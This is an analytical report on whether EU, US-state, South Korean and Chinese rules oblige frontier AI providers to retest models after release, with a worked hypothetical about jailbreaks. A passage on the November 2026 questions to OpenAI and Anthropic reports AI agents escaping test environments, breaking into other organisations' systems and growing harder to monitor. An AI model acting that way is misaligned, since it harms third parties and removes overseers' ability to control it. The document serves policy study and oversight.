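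If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, even if it does not suspect the provider of breaking a rule. The EU can therefore retest a deployed model regardless of what Article 55 requires of the provider, but it does not have to do so at any particular time.

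Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, the Commission may demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure to evaluate it, up to the level that the provider's own employees have. It may also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they have had with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. This may exclude some of the most experienced testers, since providers hire them to test models before release.

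Under Article 93 the Commission can then ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. A provider that does not comply can be fined. Providers can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 93 gives the Commission a general power to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it leaves out Article 55. The Commission therefore has no explicit power to tell a provider to carry out the evaluation that Article 55 requires. It can evaluate the model itself, request mitigation if it finds a serious concern, restrict the model, or seek a fine. A recital, however, describes requested measures as a way to enforce the obligations generally.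 Recalling a model also has little effect once its provider has published the weights.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, failing to comply with a request for information and failing to carry out a requested measure. Before it decides, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response.

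In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and a first indication that the provider has broken the Act. The dispute over Article 55 matters here because a provider that has not retested its model is much more exposed to such an order if the duty to assess continues after release. The Commission may also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly, which is the closest the enforcement rules come to an event trigger.

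### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office first used Article 91 within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) dates this to 24 August 2026, while a law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office, he quotes the document's title, and 29 August was a Saturday.

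The number of recipients is also a little unclear. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety and security, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, and another about copyright and summaries of training data, sent to more than 30 companies. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes a Commission spokesman who said only that more than 30 companies had received requests in two main areas, and who declined to name the companies.

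According to Mondaq, for some AI systems the Act distinguishes simple requests for information, which a company may ignore, from requests that the Commission makes by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for providers of general-purpose models, who must supply what the Commission asks for.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office's safety questions included how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She described both as obligations under the Act. The monitoring obligation follows fairly easily from Article 55 and recital 114. The outside testing obligation goes further than Article 55, which does not mention outside testers, while recital 114 refers to internal or independent external testing "as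 appropriate". If the Commission reads a duty of outside testing into Article 55, it may well read a duty of repeated testing into it too. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reported from the same meeting that all the companies had replied by 9 November and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

### The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

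On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Over the summer, agents (programs that pursue a task by themselves over many steps) running on the two companies' models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since.

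Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the reports are right, a provider that relies on monitoring instead of new tests will notice less with each generation of models. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She also said the companies were not always aware of what their agents were doing. Incident reporting under point (c) is a poor substitute for testing, because a provider cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

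The incidents have also raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question, and legal experts disagree on the answer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines start the life cycle at pre-training. The exclusion matters less for reassessment, because a model already on the market stays within the Act's scope when its provider retests a copy in the laboratory. The provider therefore has to contain the model during those tests as well.

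By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, requested a measure or imposed a fine. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society organisations and a group of researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the requests for information with the full range of steps, from evaluations to removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

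That capacity is still small. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. In June the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) was still inviting experts to a workshop on how qualified and independent the outside evaluators of these models should be.

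## The EU Code of Practice: events, six-month reports and exceptions

The Code of Practice gives its signatories the timetable that Article 55 lacks. But the exceptions to its six-month report are broad, and a provider that leaves a model unchanged may never have to produce one.

### What a signature means

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board consider the Code an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs, add that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

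Signing the Code mainly changes how the Commission supervises a company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for companies that follow the Code will focus on whether they keep to it. A company that has not signed can justify its own measures by comparing them with the Code, and it may receive more requests for information and for access to test its models. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

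Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Probably not all of these companies have to submit six-monthly reports, because companies without a systemic-risk model may also sign the chapter. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers.

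### Lighter tests and the full assessment

Measure 1.2 provides for two levels of assessment. One consists of "lighter-touch" evaluations, which the signatory runs throughout a model's life at trigger points it chooses. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training, a wider group of users, more computing time per answer or a new tool. The signatory must list and justify its trigger points in its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. The lighter-touch evaluations do not have to meet the Code's quality standard for evaluations (Appendix 3).

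The company considers these results and what it learns from monitoring and serious incidents. Depending on the findings, it must widen or deepen its assessment, or do a full one. In a full assessment it identifies the model's systemic risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it strengthens its safeguards or security and starts again.

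A signatory must carry out a full assessment before release and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires it to update the Model Report. An update may still involve little new testing, because the company can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The company itself decides which parts qualify. A careful company might reuse its estimate of the damage from a cyberattack but rerun all its jailbreak tests, while a less careful one might reuse the jailbreak results too.

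*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a set of recommendations from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, which makes it harder to tell whether safeguards still work after deployment. The choice of trigger points raises the same problem, because a company can commit to quick tests every three months or list only changes to the model as triggers, without setting a regular schedule.

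### The yearly review of the framework

Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must review its framework every 12 months, counting from the day it puts the model on the market. It must check whether its procedures suit the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed those procedures. If it finds that it may fail to follow them in future, it must plan how to fix the problem.

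The company must carry out the review sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or will do so. One of the Code's examples is safeguards that "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". Of all the Code's triggers, this one refers most clearly to failing safeguards, but it requires only a review of the company's procedures, which the company could complete without testing any model again.

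### The safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, a company must define in advance what makes a risk acceptable. For most risks, it sets tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Its safety margin must cover abilities the model gains after the assessment, abilities the assessment missed, and bypassed safeguards.

The Code does not set a size for the safety margin and only requires it to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". AISI's gains from two weeks' work on a scaffold suggest that a customer or a criminal could use up a small margin in the same time.

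The margin also affects when a company has to reassess. A company that left a wide margin can fairly argue that it had already allowed for one new jailbreak. If it never said how wide the margin was, it can argue the same about almost any jailbreak. The Model Report must give details of the margin, so the AI Office can check the argument.

A company's standard for acceptable risk may also change. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July 2026 meeting where signatories and the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company might accept more risk from its own models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Without that restriction, a model could pass its second assessment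 because a competitor had released a more dangerous one.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before continuing. As necessary, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model, strengthen its safeguards, and assess the model again.

### The provider's own conditions

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company therefore has to write down these conditions before release, when it has no failure to explain away.

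The conditions are more useful when they are precise. A company could specify that its justification lapses if an outside team finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in under 20 hours, or for less than $10,000. AISI and FAR.AI already measure safeguards in hours and dollars, so anyone could tell when such a condition had been met. If the condition is only that "safeguards prove ineffective", the company can later dispute whether it has been met. The Code does not require precision, and companies have little reason to offer it, because a precise condition may commit them to a full assessment. The AI Office receives the conditions with the Model Report, but the public may not see them, because the summary that companies publish only has to describe the results and the safeguards.

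### The five grounds for an update

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the company's own conditions has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances have changed materially or will do so.
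- People use the model in materially different ways or have built it into different products, or will do so.
- Serious incidents or near misses have occurred with this model or a similar one.
- Developments have materially undermined the earlier tests as a guide to real use, materially improved testing methods, or suggested for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

None of the five mentions a new jailbreak, but a jailbreak could count as a development that makes the assessment inaccurate, meet one of the company's own conditions, or lead to an incident. Since the list contains only examples, a company cannot ignore a jailbreak merely because it is not listed.

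Much depends on the word "materially", and the company is the first to decide whether it applies. FAR.AI broke xAI's and Google's models with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, and both companies have signed the Safety and Security chapter. If either decided that its justification already allowed for such results, the Code did not require it to tell the AI Office, only to keep track of its key decisions in case the Office asked.

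### The six-month report and its exceptions

If a model is among its provider's most capable models on the market, the provider must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, even if none of these events has occurred. It does not have to do so if any of the following applies:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
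- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the provider has identified.

The exception for unchanged models is the main weakness in the Code's rules on reassessment. It depends only on whether the weights and parts of the surrounding system have changed, not on changes in use or in the skill of attackers and testers. A model that stays the same is therefore exempt from the six-month report even while attacks improve, which is when a fixed date would be most useful. The provider then has to provide an update only if it learns of an event and judges it material.

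The drafters made the exception because they wanted assessments to be proportionate to the risk, and an update on an unchanged model after a quiet six months might look much like the last one. But a company doing a full assessment can already reuse whatever is still appropriate. That rule alone would have limited the work in a quiet period, and the company would still have had to state every six months that its old evidence was valid.

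A change must be material to require an event update, but the exception for unchanged models does not contain the word "material". A provider that gives its model one new tool therefore seems to lose the exception, even if the tool makes little difference. However, the Code elsewhere lists safety mitigations separately from capabilities, propensities and affordances, so a provider could argue that it may loosen a filter and keep the exception. The looser filter might still require an event update.

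### Deadlines

The Code has precise deadlines for most documents, but none for an assessment that follows an outside event.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company approves its framework | At least two weeks before release, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model |
| AI Office gets access to the framework or an update of it | Five business days after the company approves it |
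| AI Office gets access to the Model Report | By the day of release |
| Company updates the report because it is deliberately changing the model | Before the change reaches the market |
| Company updates the report after any other event | "Within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of it |
| AI Office gets access to an updated Model Report | Five business days after the company approves it |

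Measure 7.7 allows a company to submit a Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late to avoid delaying a release. This applies only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim report with its justification and any important changes in the risks.

The five-business-day deadline for updates starts only when the company gives internal approval, so slow approval also delays delivery. By contrast, a signatory must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

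Appendix 3 gives some idea of what "reasonable" might mean. It treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, and it suggests a public call of the same length for a company that has trouble finding outside evaluators. If a company holds the call and then runs the evaluations, about eight weeks pass before anyone writes the report, and the AI Office would find it hard to call that slow. The company may keep selling the model during those weeks unless it decides that the risks are unacceptable or soon will be.

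### How companies must test safeguards

Appendix 3 applies to the tests in a full assessment. The company must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the way being assessed. It must also try to stop the model from deliberately underperforming. The tests must use tools similar to those customers are likely to connect to the model.

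When the company's judgement depends on safeguards, it must test them against attacks such as jailbreaks. It has to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them or is doing so, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A test in 2027 would therefore have to include the attack methods of 2027, and a provider that reran only its 2026 attacks would fall short of the standard even if they all failed.

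Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. If the company found nobody qualified, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

These are strict requirements, but they do not help with an unchanged model if nothing triggers a full assessment.

### Models that count as similarly safe

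A provider can avoid several duties by showing that a model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Either the reference model must have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office must have its Model Report, or the model must already have been on the market when the Safety and Security chapter was published in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

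For the new model to qualify, the provider must not foresee any materially different way in which it could cause large-scale harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from small differences that do not materially add to the risk. The provider must also not know of any other difference, including in safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the provider is exempt from the six-month report and need not publish a summary of its Model Report. For each risk on which the model qualifies, the provider is also exempt from outside evaluation and from having to give outside evaluators free access after release.

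Exempting a weaker version of a well-tested model makes sense, but the benchmarks mainly compare capabilities, so they could miss a difference like the rise in harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The condition about known differences in safeguards would catch such a case only if the provider had tested the safeguards. A company could also compare a new model with an older reference model that nobody has ever fully assessed under the Code.

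If a reference model loses its status, for example because a new attack gives reasonable grounds to think it unsafe, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped on the dependent model.

### One model, three cases

Plover is an imaginary model with systemic risk. Its provider has signed the Code and releases Plover on 1 September 2026 as its most capable model, after a full assessment. The provider then leaves the weights, filters, tools and computing time unchanged. A six-month report would be due on 1 March 2027, and the provider must review its framework by 1 September 2027.

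In case A, researchers publish a new jailbreak in January 2027. In case B, attackers find one and keep it secret. In case C, the provider releases a much stronger model in December 2026, and Plover is no longer among the provider's most capable models.

| Duty | A: published jailbreak | B: secret jailbreak | C: stronger successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests (1.2) | At the provider's trigger points | At the provider's trigger points | At the provider's trigger points |
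| Post-market monitoring (3.5) | Should pick up the publication | May pick up unusual use | Continues until the provider retires Plover |
| Event update (7.6) | Due if the jailbreak is material | Not due until the provider has grounds for suspicion | Due if a material event occurs |
| Six-month report (7.6) | Not due, because Plover is unchanged | Not due, because Plover is unchanged | Not due, because Plover is not among the most capable |
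| Framework review (1.3) | Early, if the jailbreak materially undermines the framework | By 1 September 2027 | By 1 September 2027 |

The Code works best in case A. The provider monitors public forums and research, so it should learn of the jailbreak within days. It must then decide whether the jailbreak materially undermines the justification in its Model Report. If the technique works across a whole area of risk and needs little skill, it probably does, unless the report had already assumed that such attacks would succeed. If it works only on a few requests that weaker models would also answer, the provider may reasonably conclude that nothing important has changed. Experts can disagree about this, as they did about Amazon's way round Fable 5's safeguards.

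If the jailbreak is material, the provider must carry out a new full assessment, with state-of-the-art attacks on the safeguards, and send the AI Office an updated report. It can repair the filter first, because the Code requires a company to finish its assessment before releasing a deliberate change only if that change is the reason for the update, and here the reason is the jailbreak. If the provider takes two months and finishes in mid-March, no six-month report will have been due on 1 March, because Plover has not changed since September. The exception would be if the provider had trained Plover to refuse more requests, which would change its propensities.

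In case B the provider does not know about the jailbreak, so it has no reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has failed. It might learn of the jailbreak through suspicious conversations found by its monitoring, a bug bounty report of the same technique, one of its own lighter tests, or an incident in which criminals use the jailbreak to cause serious harm. Otherwise it has no obligation to act on 1 March. The first fixed date is 1 September 2027, when it must review its procedures but need not attack the model.

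A six-month report would require a new full assessment, though the provider might still miss the jailbreak. Unless the provider could show that its old results were still appropriate, outside evaluators would have to test Plover with current methods. Given AISI's record against other models, they would have a fair chance of finding this weakness or another. With no report due, the safety margin is the only provision that allows for case B, and it is the provider's estimate before release of how well attackers would do.

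If the provider had connected Plover to a new tool in November, the model's affordances would have changed and the provider would have to submit a report on 1 March. Testing for that report might expose the secret jailbreak. A provider that keeps developing its model is therefore more likely to discover such an attack than one that leaves it unchanged.

In case C, Plover loses its six-month reports because the Code compares it only with its own provider's other models. The Code does not specify how many of a provider's models count as "amongst" its most capable. A large company's third-best model may be more dangerous than a smaller company's best one, but only the smaller company's model would need a report every six months.

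The provider still has to monitor Plover, run lighter tests and respond to events. Plover may add less risk now that stronger models are available, but it may also be easier to break than they are. If the provider gives its new safeguards only to the successor, that known difference will make it harder to claim that Plover is similarly safe.

### Does a new jailbreak change a model's affordances?

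A defender of the Code could argue that the exception for unchanged models is narrower than it looks. Appendix 1.3.3, headed "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". If this vulnerability is an affordance, a new jailbreak arguably changes the model's affordances, and the provider in case A must send a report on 1 March after all.

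The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a different part of the Code, on how companies divide responsibility for risk. It interprets the wording by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and its purpose, an approach that would also help here.

The wording does not settle the question. The heading covers both affordances and other sources of risk, but the 13 entries are not sorted into the two groups, and the glossary does not define affordances. Access to tools is clearly an affordance, but vulnerability to attack is not obviously something a model can act on. "Removal of guardrails" also fits stripping the refusals out of downloaded weights better than getting round them with a prompt.

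The surrounding text counts against the argument. The same list includes the number of people who use the model, so if every entry were an affordance, a popular model's affordances would change daily and the exception would hardly ever apply. The grounds for an event update list changes in use separately from changes in affordances, and they give further training, extra tools and more computing time as examples of changes to the model. The rules on similarly safe models list affordances and safety mitigations as separate characteristics.

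The Code's purpose gives the defender's argument more support. Signatories accept that they should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a reading that ends scheduled reports while attacks improve serves that aim poorly. But the event update already covers a material jailbreak once it is public, so the narrow reading leaves a gap mainly for secret attacks. The defender's argument does not close that gap, because a provider that knows of no new attack would still believe nothing had changed.

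The argument also assumes that finding a weakness changes the model. In case A, the model was as easy to break in September as in January, and only people's knowledge of how to break it had changed. The exception probably applies to Plover. The AI Office could take the wider view in guidance, which signatories must follow when they interpret the chapter, but even then the provider in case B would not have to submit a report on 1 March.

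### Revisions

The European Commission does not appear to have revised the Code in 2026, and in September it was still offering the July 2025 version of the Safety and Security chapter. The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. It can propose changes sooner if the technology or the risks change.

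The chairs had asked for regular reviews, and for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The European Commission describes a slower process, in which signatories receive the new text, consider it and decide whether to sign. If the AI Office removed the exception for unchanged models, a company could decline to sign the revised Code. It would then have to show in some other way that an assessment from the day of release still satisfied Article 55.

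## Reassessment duties in other laws and in developers' own policies

Outside the EU, lawmakers have mostly left companies to decide whether to retest a model after release. Since 2025, three American states have passed laws on the most capable models. Each requires companies to review their safety policies every year, but not to reassess the models themselves.

"Review" can refer to activities that reveal very different things. A company may reread its policy to decide whether it still makes sense, an auditor may check the company's records to see whether staff followed the policy, or testers may attack the model again with current methods. If researchers publish a jailbreak in August that gets past Heron's filters, a policy review in September could easily miss it, and an audit would expose the problem only if the policy required a test that nobody ran.

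### California: a yearly look at the policy

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The developer's later training counts towards the total, so a model can come under the law after release. The heavier duties apply to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

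A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. The statute does not require new test results for the yearly review, so a company could meet that duty by rereading the framework and concluding that it is still sound.

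The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. The statute doesn't define a substantial modification, but the company must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to count. Further training that adds new abilities would presumably count. A new tool or a looser filter might not, since the company could argue that it had changed only the system around the model. The discovery of a new jailbreak doesn't trigger a report, because it doesn't modify the model.

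The law also covers a narrower set of risks than the EU's rules do. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information available in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion to dismiss a jailbreak by arguing that rival chatbots would give the same answer.

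SB 53 requires regular risk summaries only for companies' internal use of their models, not for customers' use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. This schedule applies to the summaries and does not require the company to carry out an assessment each quarter.

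Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, so a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone would not qualify. The developer does not have to retest the model after an incident.

SB 53 itself would therefore not require a test of the imaginary model Plover in any of the three cases (a published jailbreak, a secret one, a stronger successor), but the provider's own framework might.

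### When a company's promise becomes enforceable

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that fails to publish a required document, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. If Heron's provider promises in its framework to attack every deployed model again each September, skipping a year is a violation, but the Attorney General would struggle to prove one if the provider promises to do so only "where appropriate".

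Companies therefore have a reason to write less precise policies, since a definite testing interval exposes them to much more liability than a vague one. The EU Code limits this vagueness by requiring signatories to list and justify their trigger points for lighter tests. A company that published the same framework in the EU and California would make those trigger points enforceable in California. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification, so a promise to test every six months binds it only until the next revision.

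California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU's ceiling for the same company would be at least €15 million. The difference is far greater for the largest developers, because California's maximum, unlike the EU's, does not grow with revenue. Publicity may do more than the fine to make a company keep its promise.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a model, which could apply to claims based on old test results. For example, a company would risk violating the law if it kept telling customers that nobody could break its safeguards after learning that somebody had. However, the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, and it does not clearly require a company to correct a claim that was true when published.

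An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. A later analysis by the committee lists other cuts, including a reduction of the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Each year from 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of terms such as "frontier model" to keep pace with the technology.

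### New York: the final text asks for less than the first

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and then replaced most of its contents at the governor's request. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The version that lawmakers first passed focused more on the models. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it would have required a large developer to account for any changes in its models' capabilities when it reviewed its safety protocol each year. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in service and five years after that. These records would have helped with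 reassessment, because a later tester could have repeated the first team's set-up.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), includes neither requirement among its transparency duties. It closely follows California's SB 53, with the same threshold for frontier models, yearly review of the framework, and report before a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, a phrase that SB 53 does not include.

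New York gives the state slightly more control over timing than California does. Developers must submit summaries of assessments of internal use every three months unless they request a different schedule and a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to it. In California, developers only have to tell the state about a different schedule. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

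The new office can also make rules. It could perhaps use this power to clarify when a model counts as substantially modified, and so whether a new tool requires a new report. It seems less able to order regular testing of unchanged models, since the duties its rules would spell out don't require it.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The higher penalty for repeated violations could matter for a company that skips a promised test every year.

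### Illinois: an independent audit every year

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in early July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and the audits become compulsory only in 2028.

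The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for audits of their financial accounts, but it may not make payment depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

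The developer must let the auditor see all the materials reasonably needed for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets it may insist that the auditor work on its premises, and it may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then writes a report on four main matters:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
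- the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for them and what powers they have
- the method of the audit and the auditor's conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The statute does not require the auditor to test the model, so whether the audit reveals anything about a deployed model depends on the framework. Suppose Heron's provider promised in its framework to attack the model every six months and skipped the second round. The auditor should find the gap and report it as a material deviation. If the provider ran the second round on time but only reused the first round's attacks, the audit would probably find nothing wrong, unless the framework specified current methods. If the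 framework set no interval, the auditor would have no missed test to report.

An auditor with access to internal records can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Regulators and other outsiders usually cannot tell this from published documents. The law also requires developers to publish the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, to make the claims easier to verify.

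Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the Attorney General can enforce Illinois's penalties. They match New York's, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the Illinois General Assembly's pre-enactment print of the bill, failing to have the audit done is itself a violation.

The three state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so companies have to prepare for the state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes. SB 53 does not apply where federal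 law overrides it. In Illinois, developers may comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles Article 55 of the EU's Act more than it does the American laws. Companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle. They must also have arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must report the results to the science ministry. The life-cycle wording supports a continuing duty and, unlike in the EU, appears in the article itself. But the Act sets no interval for reassessment and does not define the events that make an assessment obsolete. Fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced at the start that it would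 wait at least a year before imposing them.

China has come closest to a fixed schedule, although for a different kind of risk. Under the rules on generative AI services that took effect in August 2023, a provider whose publicly available service could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published technical requirements for these assessments. Providers had to keep a list of at least 10,000 filter terms, updated at least weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. They also had to reassess the model themselves after an important update. A national standard replaced the 2024 document in November 2025.

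The weekly interval applied to the filter list and the monthly one to the questions. A provider could refresh the question bank without putting every question to the model, though it would have little other reason to refresh it. Much of the material concerned forbidden content, including political content, so following the schedule would show little about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. The schedule does show that a regulator can require a safeguard to be maintained at fixed intervals, whether or not the model changes. Under the 2023 rules, authorities can order a provider to correct a fault and, in serious cases, to suspend the service.

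### How often companies commit to testing

The American laws mostly hold large developers to their own frameworks, so a duty to retest would have to come from those frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

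One criterion was how often a company commits to evaluating its models' capabilities. Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only company to give both a time interval and an amount of additional computing power after which it would test again. The South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% for promising an evaluation every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less because they had not committed to a regular schedule.

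Testing at set time intervals and testing after set increases in training compute catch different changes. A company that tests only after a large increase in training compute could go indefinitely without retesting a finished model, even as the tools around it improve. Microsoft committed in its framework to re-evaluating its models at least every six months to measure how much further training and better tools had added to their capabilities. Such a test should detect gains like those from AISI's improved scaffold.

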